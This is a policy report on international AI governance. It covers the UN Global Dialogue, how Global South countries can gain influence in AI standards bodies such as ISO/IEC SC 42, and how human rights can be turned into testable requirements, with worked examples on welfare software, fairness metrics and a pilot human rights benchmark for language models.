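The second Dialogue takes place in New York on 3–4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its co-chairs are the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Travel may be harder than in 2026. Since 2025 the United States has restricted visas for citizens of dozens of countries, many of them African. A treaty obliges it to admit delegates to the UN, but in August 2025 it refused visas to Palestinian officials who planned to attend the General Assembly that September. Delegates should apply for visas early and have a colleague in New York who can speak for them if they cannot travel.

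The new co-chairs must do more than their predecessors. Under resolution 79/325, they will hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The co-chairs must take other stakeholders' contributions into account, but only governments will decide what is agreed. A civil society group therefore needs at least one government to propose its wording.

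A realistic proposal would be short. It could say, for example, that governments that accept each other's AI tests should ensure that people affected by the tested systems are protected from discrimination and have a way to complain. This would be a modest step, because the General Assembly's March 2024 resolution already calls on states to stop using AI that can't comply with human rights law. If the proposal failed, the sponsors could fall back on a clause about children, whom the first co-chairs singled out. That would be easier to agree on, but it wouldn't protect adults, such as someone refused a loan by a faulty system.

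The common understandings will feed into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. Schoemaker argues that much depends on the scope of the review, which is up to co-facilitators appointed by the President of the General Assembly. A narrow review would only check progress on the Compact's paragraphs, while a wide one could compare the G7's code, the World AI Cooperation Organization and other arrangements against a single set of expectations, with every affected country present. Governments that want interoperability to include a minimum standard on human rights should press for a wide review before its terms are settled.

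At the same review, the General Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue, and on what terms. Governments that want recurring regional meetings, or explanations when proposals are rejected, could ask the Assembly to require them in the new mandate, so that they no longer depend on each year's co-chairs.

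## Getting seats, votes and funding in technical standards bodies

Governments can agree at the UN that AI rules should be compatible, but committees of engineers, auditors and company specialists write most of the detail that makes them compatible. The main committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which ISO and IEC run jointly. A country that does not take part may later find the committee's definitions in a foreign law or a supplier's contract.

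### Why voluntary standards bind

A law can back a standard without making it compulsory. States sometimes accept compliance with a standard as evidence of lawful behaviour, according to *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023), a study by the UN human rights office (OHCHR). Under the EU AI Act, for example, if a developer follows a European standard that the European Commission has listed for the purpose, regulators presume that it has met the matching legal duty. Colorado's AI law, as adopted in 2024, let companies cite compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 in their defence. Public buyers can also back a standard without any law. If a large hospital group accepts bids only from certified suppliers, a small company in Kampala has to pay an auditor or lose the sale.

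Trade rules also give standards force. The World Trade Organization (WTO) requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. In 2002, Peru used this rule to win a case against the EU, which had reserved the name "sardines" for a species found mainly in European waters. Peru relied on an international food standard that let other species carry the name with a qualifier. The same rule could work against a country that wants AI requirements stricter than those in a standard it had no part in writing. The rule covers goods, so it would apply to a medical scanner with AI inside but probably not to a chatbot sold online. The WTO's rules on services are looser.

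### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, guides organisations through assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society. It is probably SC 42's closest equivalent to a human rights impact assessment. National standards bodies, other ISO and IEC committees, and international organisations with the highest liaison status can all propose a standard. A ministry or a university has to persuade its national body first. A proposal then goes through these stages:

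1. **Proposal.** SC 42 agreed to put the idea for 42005 to a ballot in April 2022, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), its parent committee. Such ballots last 12 weeks. A proposal passes if two-thirds of the voting members that take a position approve it and at least five promise experts.
2. **Working draft.** National bodies send experts to a working group, and a project editor keeps the text. The editor of 42005 came from Germany.
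3. **Committee draft.** National bodies send written comments over two to four months, and the working group answers each one.
4. **Draft international standard.** National bodies vote and comment again. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members that take a position approve it and no more than a quarter of all the votes cast are against. By September 2024, ISO/IEC 42005 had reached this stage, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024).
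5. **Final draft.** Members vote yes or no, and it is too late for technical changes. ISO skips this vote if the previous draft passed without any.
6. **Publication.** ISO and IEC published 42005 in May 2025, about three years after SC 42 agreed to hold the first ballot.

Suppose a West African standards body wants organisations to consult affected people in their own languages during an impact assessment. At the proposal stage, it could ask for one line in the outline, and the experts would then write the draft from that outline. At the committee draft stage, it would need to name a clause, give a reason and supply replacement wording. An editor can't do much with a general comment that the draft neglects Africa. At the draft international standard stage, the body could vote no and offer to change its vote if the working group accepted the sentence. By the final draft, it could only try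 to defeat the whole standard.

The most important choices may come before the proposal. In October 2019, SC 42 set up an advisory group on a management standard for AI. It approved a study justifying the standard in April 2020 and the project itself that October. The resulting standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023. A country that joined only for the last year could correct clauses, but it was too late to ask whether companies should be certified for how they manage AI or for what their products do.

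Newcomers also miss deadlines. SC 42's October 2024 plenary opened on the 7th, but its agenda required members to submit initial contributions by 12 August (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). A ministry that began preparing in September would have been too late to submit one.

### Who holds the seats and the pen

Full members of an ISO committee, called participating members, must vote and can nominate drafters. Observing members receive the documents and may comment. SC 42 had 31 participating and 16 observing members in December 2020, according to an archived ISO page. By September 2025 it had 49 participating and 26 observing members, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

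The plan doesn't break membership down by region, but it puts developing countries at about a third of members, or roughly 25 of the 75. The 2024 plan gave the same share, so their membership has grown only as fast as that of richer countries. More than 100 developing countries have no seat of either kind.

Leadership posts are much more concentrated. The table covers the 19 officers in the 2025 plan and the 27 project editors whom SC 42 reappointed in October 2024, listed in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). A few people hold more than one post.

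| Country | Officer posts, 2025 | Editor posts, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | 2 |
| Ireland | 4 | 0 |
| Japan | 3 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 0 | 4 |
| South Korea | 0 | 3 |
| Canada | 0 | 2 |
| China | 1 | 2 |
| India | 0 | 2 |
| South Africa | 1 | 0 |
| Other European countries and Australia | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 19 | 27 |

Developing countries hold two of the 19 officer posts and four of the 27 editor posts, and no editor comes from Africa or Latin America. South Africa's one post is still useful, because its expert co-leads the group on natural language processing on behalf of ISO's committee on language and terminology.

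According to ISO, the American chair's term runs until the end of 2027. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides the secretariat. ISO expects chairs to put their national position aside, and the lists are not evidence that anyone has failed to do so. But officers plan the agenda, and editors propose how to answer comments.

Ireland, with about five million people, holds as many officer posts in SC 42 as the United States. A small country can evidently become influential there by sending the same people for years, though a rich economy and English as a working language help.

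Companies often help shape the positions of national delegations. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia as members of the American group that prepares positions for SC 42. These firms can pay staff to attend calls every week, while poorer countries rely more on volunteers. The *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42*, from India's standards body, BIS, records that some people who had offered to work on 42005 gave "no further response". India has far more AI specialists than most countries in the Global South, so a shortage of experts is unlikely to fully explain this.

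### Voting power and influence over the text

SC 42's chair, Diab, describes its system as one country, one vote. This gives developing countries more formal power than the table of posts suggests. If all 49 participating members voted for or against a draft international standard and nobody else voted, 13 votes against would be more than a quarter, which is enough to stop it. Developing countries would have about 16 of the 49 votes if their share of participating members is also a third. But they seldom vote as a group, and stopping a draft only sends it back to the same editor.

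Votes also protect proposals from the Global South. In October 2024 SC 42 considered three proposals with Indian editors, on removing personal details from training data, the reliability of AI systems, and the quality of generative AI's output. The United States objected to all three, Britain and Australia to two, and Germany to one. All three went to a ballot anyway, and a year later SC 42 listed the quality of generative AI's output among its new areas of work.

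Brazil abstained on these three proposals and on the other three that SC 42 sent to ballot that week. The resolutions don't record its reasons. It may have been waiting for instructions, or nobody may have had time to read six sets of documents. ISO leaves abstentions out of the count, so Brazil did not affect the results despite having a full seat.

A final vote lets a country accept or reject what others have written. Countries influence the draft by proposing the outline, editing the text, and attending the calls where the working group settles comments. For a country with one specialist, an active role in one project is probably worth more than a vote on all 61 projects in SC 42's programme.

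### ITU, the European bodies and IEEE

Other bodies besides SC 42 write AI standards, and a country shut out of one may have a better chance in another.

| Body | Who votes | Who drafts | Position of a Global South country |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | National standards bodies | Their nominated experts | Can join if its national body is a member of ISO or IEC |
| ITU | States | States, companies and universities | Already a member |
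| CEN-CENELEC | National bodies of 34 European countries | Mostly European experts | No vote |
| IEEE | Individuals or organisations that join a ballot group | Anyone who joins a working group | No seat as a country, but its engineers can take part |

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has 194 member states and, by its own count, more than 1,000 companies, universities and other members. Only states can vote, but ITU rarely needs a vote. Its standards director describes every step as a consensus decision (ITU, 2025), and one state's objection is normally enough to block a standard with regulatory consequences. Governments from the Global South are therefore better placed in ITU than in any other standards body, though their citizens may not be. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including the camera maker Dahua, were shaping ITU's standards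 for facial recognition, and that African governments often adopt ITU standards as policy. An African ministry that can block such a standard will protect people from it only if it wants to and has staff to read the draft.

CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, are writing the standards that will support the AI Act. Their members must adopt these as national standards and withdraw any that conflict. Non-members can still influence some of these standards through SC 42, because agreements between the European and international bodies allow joint drafting. For example, SC 42 has planned a joint ballot with the European AI committee on specifications for the functional safety of AI. A country that sells software to Europe should concentrate on the SC 42 projects that have a European counterpart.

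The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association, so an engineer in Accra can join a working group without asking a ministry. OHCHR cites IEEE's standard on algorithmic bias as directly relevant to human rights. However, IEEE standards have less official weight. OHCHR reports criticism that the WTO in effect recognises only ISO, IEC and ITU as international standards bodies.

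### The WTO committee's six principles

In 2000 the WTO Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade adopted six principles for international standards. They give poorer countries their best legal argument for getting help to take part in standards bodies.

| Principle | What it asks of a standards body | What a country could argue from it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Announce work early and allow time for written comments | Eight weeks is too short for a ministry that has to translate the documents |
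| Openness | Admit the relevant bodies of all WTO members at every stage | Working group calls should rotate between time zones |
| Impartiality and consensus | Take all views into account and favour no supplier or country | Editors should explain why they rejected a comment |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Meet regulatory and market needs and reflect science from various countries | A language standard tested only on English doesn't qualify |
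| Coherence | Avoid duplicating or contradicting other international standards | SC 42 and ITU shouldn't define the same term differently |
| Development dimension | Look for practical ways to help developing countries take part | A committee should have a travel fund or a twinning scheme |

A country can use the principles to ask for changes inside a committee, or to question whether a finished text counts as an international standard. The second use has a precedent in a 2012 dispute over dolphin-safe tuna labels. The WTO's appeal judges refused to treat an agreement among mostly states in the Americas as an international standard, because other countries could join only by invitation. SC 42 would pass that test easily, since any national member of ISO or IEC can join. No WTO ruling has disqualified a standard just because poor countries couldn't afford to attend.

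The trade agreement also states that developing countries need not base their regulations on international standards that don't suit their development, financial and trade needs. A government could cite this to defend requiring tests in local languages that an ISO standard omits. For now, such arguments are more useful in meetings than in litigation. The WTO's appeals body has had no judges for several years, so a losing government can block a ruling by filing an appeal that nobody can hear.

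### The UN human rights office's study and what followed

The Human Rights Council requested OHCHR's 2023 study. The office held an expert consultation in Geneva in February 2023 and collected written submissions. Like Schoemaker, the study finds that standards reflect their writers' interests, and it adds that design decisions can make human rights violations easier or harder.

Internet standards offer the clearest examples of how technical design affects human rights. The original protocol for web pages had no built-in encryption, which later helped states run mass surveillance programmes. The system that turns website names into numerical addresses gives governments a convenient place to block sites. In 2015, however, the Internet Engineering Task Force introduced error code 451, which shows users that a page is unavailable for legal reasons, so they know there is an order to challenge.

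The study advises governments not to endorse standards that could harm human rights (IETF, *UN report calls for new era for digital governance*) and also makes recommendations to standards bodies. The Czech Republic took the study to ITU's governing council in 2023. In July 2025 the Human Rights Council adopted a further resolution by consensus (Digital Watch, *Embedding Human Rights in AI Standards*). OHCHR has also drafted a second report, on practical models for bringing human rights expertise into standards bodies, and took comments on it until 26 August 2025 (OHCHR, 2025).

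ISO, IEC and ITU jointly issued the Seoul Statement on 2 December 2025 at a summit for more than 300 people from 65 countries, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). The statement commits them to consider the social as well as the technical side of AI, involve more kinds of participants, and build capacity. As quoted in ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025), it also commits them to "deepen the understanding of the interplay between international standards and human rights", which they could do by holding workshops.

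Global Network Initiative's *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* points out that some AI standards refer to "applicable legal requirements" instead of international human rights norms, which leaves the same gap as a treaty clause tied only to national law. Others replace human rights with words such as "ethics" or "trust". Better understanding alone won't solve this problem, but a delegation can at least check every draft for these phrases and propose a reference to international human rights law. Whether a standard can express a right at all is a question for the people who draft requirements.

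### What helps countries take part

#### Lessons from food standards

The longest effort to fund participation has been in food standards. The UN's food and health agencies run the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which wrote the sardine standard. In 2003 they launched the Codex Trust Fund to help developing countries take part. For about twelve years, the fund paid for officials from more than 100 countries to attend Codex meetings. It asked the less poor countries to cover a growing share of the cost before they left the scheme.

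Evaluations of the first fund found that it had widened attendance. They found less evidence that the new delegates had become effective, since many countries had no working national committee to prepare positions, and some attended less once the money stopped. In 2016 the agencies set up a second fund that focuses less on travel and gives countries grants for up to three years to build the committees, procedures and expertise that a delegation needs.

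The first fund also paid for researchers in Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Mali and Sudan to measure fungal toxins in sorghum, a staple there, so that Codex would have African data when it considered limits on them. A similar fund for AI could pay universities to measure how often medical software fails in Hausa or Quechua, and give the results to SC 42's language group before drafting starts.

Codex is an imperfect model, because most countries already had food inspectors who could join a national committee, while few have officials who test AI. This difference makes its main lesson more relevant, since a trust fund for AI standards that paid only for travel would probably repeat the first fund's weakness.

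#### Other remedies

In twinning, an experienced national body shares a committee role with a newer one and trains it on the job. In February 2025 ISO's management board approved a twinning arrangement between Sweden and Ghana for the committee on menstrual products, according to ISO's *TMB Resolutions 2025* (2025). This gives Ghana practice in running a committee. An SC 42 working group could do the same by pairing an Irish or Japanese secretary with one from Kenya or Colombia. It would cost little, but the experienced partner would have to give up some control.

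Remote attendance saves the most money. SC 42 held six plenaries in a row online during the pandemic, and about half of the roughly 250 people at its current meetings attend virtually. Membership has grown throughout, but this may be due to growing interest in AI rather than the online meetings. Remote delegates miss the corridor conversations where people settle disputes, and some have to join at 3 a.m. Drafting on a shared platform avoids both problems. ISO and IEC have one, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) set up a group in May 2025 to gather feedback on it.

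Translation tends to come too late to help countries comment on drafts. Spanish-speaking countries share the work of translating ISO standards, but mostly after publication. SC 42 works in English, so committees in Maputo or Dakar have to comment in English. AI can now give a Portuguese- or French-speaking committee a usable first translation of a draft overnight, if ISO's copyright rules allow it. An expert would still have to check words such as "shall", which marks a requirement, and "should", which marks a recommendation.

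A single ISO standard on AI costs roughly 200 Swiss francs, while ITU gives most of its standards away. In April 2023, SC 42 supported a request to make its terminology standard free. The EU's highest court ruled in March 2024 that European standards that support legislation form part of EU law, and that the public interest in reading them can override copyright. Free publication helps small companies comply and lets journalists check what a certificate means, but it doesn't help anyone change a draft, which would require national bodies to share drafts with the groups they consult.

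Civil society groups can get a seat through liaison status. ISO currently lists 28 liaison organisations for SC 42, including Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, UNESCO and, at working-group level only, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. Liaisons can't vote, but those with fuller status can propose work, as the OECD did with a project that SC 42 adopted. None of the 28 is a civil society group based in the Global South. A coalition of digital rights groups from several regions could apply for one shared seat, but it would still need someone with the time to fill it.

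ISO's members elected three developing countries, Brazil, Colombia and Uganda, to its Council for 2026–2028 (ISO, 2025). The Council doesn't write AI standards, but it oversees ISO's policies and finances, so these countries could use their seats to press for a participation fund.

### What following one committee might cost

SC 42 holds two plenaries a year, each lasting about five days, and its working groups meet online in between. The budget below is for a lower-income country that wants to follow the committee and contribute to one or two projects. The prices are assumptions, which a national body should replace with local prices.

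| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technical officer | Half of a $24,000 salary | $12,000 |
| Two outside experts | 30 days each at $150 a day | $9,000 |
| Travel | One delegate to two plenaries at $3,500 a trip | $7,000 |
| National committee | Four meetings at $1,000 each | $4,000 |
| Translation | 100 pages at $30 a page | $3,000 |
| Total | | $35,000 |

The total leaves out the national body's fee to ISO or IEC, which covers all its committees. On these assumptions, travel is a fifth of the cost and the two kinds of paid expertise make up three-fifths. If a donor paid only for travel, the country would have to raise the other $28,000. Rich regions also subsidise expertise, as the EU does through its StandICT grant scheme, which pays European specialists for their work on digital standards.

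Five neighbouring countries could share the officer, experts, travel and translation while each held its own national meetings. This would cost $51,000 in total, or $10,200 each, and they would still have five votes. The arrangement would work best in a region with a common language and similar priorities, and each country would need someone who could disagree with the shared expert.

### Does openness slow the work?

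AI companies release new models every few months, while 42005 took three years. Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* quotes Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, as calling the typical standards cycle "not fit for purpose for what AI needs". Adding participants can lengthen that cycle, because they submit more comments, each of which needs an answer, and newcomers may reopen questions that the specialists have settled. When a standard is late, companies follow their own methods and regulators have nothing to compare them with.

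SC 42's record gives this argument little support. From December 2020 to September 2025, its membership rose from 47 countries to 75, and the number of its published standards rose from six to 40. New members can cause delays, but they can also add capacity because they bring editors and reviewers. The committee does miss deadlines, and in October 2024 it extended the schedules of five projects. But rich countries hold most of the drafting posts, so it would be hard to blame the delays on the Global South.

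Leaving people out early can also delay compatibility by years, even if it saves a committee a few months of drafting. If a standard for medical software does not account for patients who speak minority languages, health ministries will either write conflicting rules or demand a revision, and mutual recognition of test results will be harder to negotiate.

The objection is strongest for urgent technical matters, such as how to test whether a new model can help with cyberattacks. For these, a small group could publish a short specification with an expiry date, and the full committee could revise it before it became permanent. ISO already publishes technical specifications, which are faster to produce than full standards and need less agreement. Governments should be slow to write such a document into law, because a temporary text drafted by a few companies would then bind everyone else.

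## Turning human rights into requirements that can be tested

If a standard said only that "the system shall respect the right to social security", no auditor could check whether a product complied. Before anyone can test a system against a right, someone has to specify what would count as a violation in that system, what evidence would reveal one, and who would have to act on that evidence.

### From a right to a requirement

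Suppose a welfare ministry receives 10,000 claims a month for a child allowance, and 7,000 of the families qualify. The ministry wants to use software that assesses claims from official records and mobile-money accounts. It can get from the right to a testable requirement in seven steps:

1. **Right.** The social covenant recognises a right to social security, and states may not discriminate in granting it.
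2. **Affected people.** These are the parents who apply and the children who depend on the money. Cash traders, families without birth certificates and people who write in a minority language face a higher risk of error.
3. **Way the system could violate the right.** The software counts every mobile-money transfer as income. A market trader who collects contributions for a savings group therefore looks well off, and the software recommends refusing her claim.
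4. **Safeguard.** The software may approve claims but not refuse them. A caseworker with the power to overrule it decides every doubtful claim.
5. **Evidence.** Every three months, experienced officials decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the first decision. The ministry then compares the errors across groups.
6. **Threshold.** The ministry may wrongly refuse no more than 2% of qualifying families overall, and no more than 3% in any group from step 2. Above either limit, it must stop using the software until somebody has fixed the fault.
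7. **Person responsible.** The head of benefits signs the results and can switch the software off. The supplier must hand over its records and correct faults.

The limits are invented, but a real requirement needs this much detail. It also has to define each percentage, because a supplier would probably rather publish whichever figure is lower. If 7,000 families qualify and the ministry refuses 3,200 families, including 350 who qualify, it has wrongly refused 5% of qualifying families (350 of 7,000), but 11% of its refusals are wrong (350 of 3,200).

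Small samples also leave the true error rate uncertain. If officials check 50 qualifying families in one language group and find two wrongful refusals, the measured rate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 13%. With 20 wrongful refusals among 500 families, the plausible range is about 2.5% to 6%, which still includes the 3% limit. The requirement therefore has to specify whether the ministry passes or fails when the result is inconclusive. Human rights law expects governments to justify limits on rights, so it makes sense to require the ministry to show that its rate is under 3%.

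The same software affects other rights, and each needs its own requirement.

| Right | Possible violation | Safeguard | Evidence | Threshold | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Staff look up neighbours' accounts | Access only for open claims | Monthly check of access logs | No unauthorised look-ups | Data protection officer |
| Effective remedy | Families can't pay rent while they wait for an appeal | Provisional payments | Dates in appeal files | All appeals decided within 30 days | Head of appeals |
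| Information | Refusal letters give only a code | Reasons in plain language | Interviews with 100 refused claimants | At least 90 can explain the reason | Head of claims |

Comparing errors across groups requires data on which group each claimant belongs to, and claimants may have good reasons to withhold it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, allows more developers and users of AI to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Its preamble gives scoring tools for public permits and licences as an example. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of nine civil society organisations, warns that the change could make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. The ministry could reduce this risk by letting the national statistics office hold the group data and return only totals.

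### Human rights impact assessment and HUDERIA

The second and third steps are the easiest to get wrong, because a development team may never have heard of savings groups. A human rights impact assessment can bring such problems to light before deployment. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out a method for AI, which the Alan Turing Institute in London first drafted. It has four elements:

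1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The team describes the system, its data and its setting, and maps whom it could harm and how. It then decides how much more assessment the system needs, and whether anyone should build it at all. The "zero questions" for that decision include whether existing methods would solve the problem better.
2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The team consults people whom the system may affect.
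3. **Risk and impact assessment.** The team examines how each harm could come about, looks for harms it has missed, and judges their severity and probability.
4. **Mitigation plan.** The team chooses measures, assigns responsibility for them and, where appropriate, sets out how people can get a remedy. Avoiding harm comes first, then reducing it, then restoring people to their earlier situation, and finally compensating them.

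The team repeats the process as the system or its surroundings change. For the child allowance, avoiding harm could mean not using mobile-money data at all, and restoring people would mean paying wrongly refused families the payments they missed.

#### How severity is judged

Under HUDERIA, severity has the same three parts as in the UN Guiding Principles: scale (gravity), scope (reach and duration) and reversibility. Teams estimate probability separately. They also have to ask whether some groups would suffer more from the same harm, since a month without the allowance may inconvenience one family but lead to eviction for another.

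HUDERIA doesn't prescribe a formula for combining these judgements, and a careless formula could mislead. Suppose a team scores scale and scope from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Wrongly refusing 350 families might score 4 for scale and 1 for scope, which gives 4. Sending all 10,000 letters two days late might score 1 and 5, which gives 5. The team would then fix the late letters first. The Council of Europe advises teams to consider both grave harm to a few people and mild harm to many, which a single score can hide. A simple precaution is to set a level of gravity above which the team must deal with a harm, however few people it affects.

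#### Where affected people take part

Under HUDERIA, the main opportunity for affected people to take part comes after the first risk analysis and before the detailed assessment. The team identifies the affected groups, considers how its members' backgrounds may limit what they notice, sets objectives, chooses a method and carries out the consultation. It is asked to consider including people who face disproportionate risk, are especially vulnerable to harm, or have little influence over the system. Affected people may also help set priorities in the mitigation plan.

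Talking with market traders for an afternoon would probably reveal the savings-group problem. But the team can decide not to consult anyone, and most of the wording on participation is qualified by "as appropriate". Consultation would count as meaningful participation only if it took place while the ministry could still change the data, the contract or the decision to buy.

#### Legal status and the European equivalent

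The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers approved the HUDERIA methodology in February 2025 and the supporting material for its first element a year later. The April 2026 edition did not yet include the detailed material on consultation. HUDERIA is not binding, and its supporting material does not set minimum standards, so a foreign regulator learns very little from hearing that a team used HUDERIA. The regulator should ask whom the team consulted, which harms it ranked highest, and what it changed as a result.

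The EU AI Act has its own version, the fundamental rights impact assessment ("fundamental rights" is the EU's usual term for the rights in its Charter). Public bodies and some companies must complete one before they use certain high-risk systems. EDRi reports that this duty remains after the 2026 amendments, but that organisations may refer to parts of a data protection assessment they have already done. This saves work where the two overlap, but a data protection assessment could confirm that the ministry stores mobile-money records securely and still miss that its software refuses traders.

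The delay to the high-risk duties gives public bodies time to practise. According to EDRi, many of these duties start on 2 December 2027, and public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes a guide to the European assessment that includes consultation with affected people and public transparency. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law wrote the guide with Denmark's national human rights institute.

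### Two frameworks that both require fairness

Once a team has identified discrimination as a risk, the team has to choose how to measure it. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply for loans, and the same software assesses them all.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and accepted (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified but accepted (10%) | 50 | 80 |
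| All accepted | 450 (45%) | 240 (24%) |

The software satisfies equal opportunity, which requires that qualified people have the same chance of acceptance whatever their group, but it fails demographic parity, which requires that groups have similar acceptance rates. American employment regulators use a rough version of demographic parity, under which a group's rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. Group B's rate is 53% of Group A's, which is below that threshold.

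More accurate software wouldn't remove the conflict. If *q* is the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the acceptance rate for qualified people and *f* the rate for unqualified people, then:

acceptance rate = *q* × *t* + (1 − *q*) × *f*

When *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the gap between their acceptance rates equals the difference in *q* multiplied by (*t* − *f*). Here that is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percentage points. Perfect software, with *t* at 100% and *f* at zero, would widen the gap to 30 points. The gap closes only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people, or if the software accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it useless.

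Equal opportunity constrains only *t*, so a developer could pass both tests by raising *f* for Group B. The system would have to accept 290 of that group's 800 unqualified applicants, or 36%, compared with 10% in Group A. Unqualified applicants in Group A could complain of unequal treatment, and a lender would expect more defaults.

The better rule depends partly on what "qualified" means. The law defines who qualifies for a child allowance, and the most urgent question is whether those families get paid. Earlier discrimination may explain why fewer people in one group have the grades required for university, so a gap in acceptance rates deserves more attention there than it does for the allowance.

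Official records can also be wrong about who qualifies. Suppose 100 of the "unqualified" people in Group B do qualify but lack a birth certificate, and the software accepts ten of them. The software then accepts 170 of Group B's 300 qualified people, or 57%. The measured rate is still 80%, so an auditor who uses the ministry's records would not find the problem.

Suppose one country's framework requires equal opportunity and another's requires similar acceptance rates. Both requirements are labelled "fair", so a crosswalk that matched them by wording would show no gap, but the software in the table would pass in the first country and fail in the second. The regulators could still share the testing if the developer gave them, along with the certificate, the counts for each group and the method for deciding who was qualified. Each regulator could then apply its own rule without repeating the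 whole test.

### A pilot benchmark for language models

Ministries and companies may also use language models to help write impact assessments or to advise people on their rights. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can reason about human rights law. Its pilot benchmark, HumRightsBench, covers only the right to water.

Each test starts with a realistic story. In one, residents of a poor settlement depend on expensive private boreholes and a few public taps that are often dry. More specific situations follow, such as a government budget that favours industrial projects over the settlement's pipes. The model must identify the main kind of violation, choose the legal rule that applies, rank several rules by authority and relevance, and propose remedies. The researchers recruited 16 human rights experts to check the stories and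 questions.

They ran four models in May 2026, repeating each question with the answers in a different order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the violation, first question | 52.0 | 47.3 | 54.0 | 39.4 |
| Identify the violation, second question | 67.5 | 59.5 | 71.0 | 51.9 |
| Choose the rule | 71.5 | 77.4 | 76.5 | 49.4 |
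| Rank the rules | 22.5 | 18.0 | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| Propose remedies | 55.0 | 52.0 | 63.0 | 53.1 |
| Overall | 53.7 | 50.8 | 57.7 | 33.9 |

The three large commercial models were better at choosing the rule than at identifying the violation. This is a problem for impact assessments, because an assessor who starts from the wrong problem can cite the right treaty and still propose the wrong safeguard. The very low ranking scores are less informative, since Thais and colleagues set a strict pass mark and acknowledge that the task barely tests how models apply rules to facts.

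The pilot has serious limits. Three of its nine stories received no expert ratings because reviewers dropped out. Experts passed the rule-choice questions in 91% of their ratings, but the ranking questions in only 63%. The remedy scores are the least reliable. A program marked the answers by how closely they resembled reference answers, and the researchers set its pass mark using 40 answers rated by two people, who agreed on which should pass hardly more often than chance would predict. Developers have also released stronger models since May.

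Thais and colleagues suggest that results from the full benchmark could inform HUDERIA and the EU's assessments. The pilot is too small for that, but its results are a good reason not to let a model draw up the list of possible violations alone. Even a perfect score would only show a model's knowledge of the law, and the child allowance software could run on such a model and still refuse the trader.

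### Criticism of technical safety standards

#### Safety depends on the whole system

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) criticises the International AI Safety Report for concentrating on technical ways to make models safer. It draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that studies accidents in systems of people, software and organisations. In this discipline, nobody can call a component safe without knowing where and how people will use it.

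Reliability is therefore neither sufficient nor always necessary for safety. An accurate facial recognition system can help a government persecute a minority, while pilots fly safely with imperfect weather forecasts because they get updates and are trained for sudden changes. Dobbe argues that product safety standards can never be enough to manage AI safety because they focus on technical measures.

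In the child allowance example, the software might flag doubtful claims correctly in the laboratory, but if caseworkers have three minutes per claim and a target for closing files, they may refuse nearly everyone it flags. A test of the software alone would miss these errors, but the quarterly check in step 5 would detect them because it measures the ministry's final decisions.

#### What happened in Europe

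The EU is trying to turn human rights into testable requirements largely through technical standards. Product standards and the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules, have long covered goods such as toys and machinery. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that nobody had previously used such standards or the mark to certify compliance with fundamental rights.

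CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard sent out for comment in May, extends risk management for product safety to fundamental rights. Providers, meaning the companies or public bodies that put a system on the market or into service under their own name, must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft specifies no acceptable levels and its annex on fundamental rights is only guidance. Two providers could therefore both follow the standard even if one accepted 1% wrongful refusals and the other 5%.

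According to ETUC, the draft standard on bias covers only bias that the provider or user did not intend. If a ministry deliberately told its supplier to exclude an ethnic group, other laws would have to deal with it.

Drafting has also been difficult. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that drafts that passed public consultation could skip the final vote, with comments held over for the next version. The draft on quality management, which covers how a provider organises its work, then failed its consultation in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) reported in July that the revised draft had become the first published standard supporting the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*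 (2026) gives 14 October as the date the standard takes legal effect.

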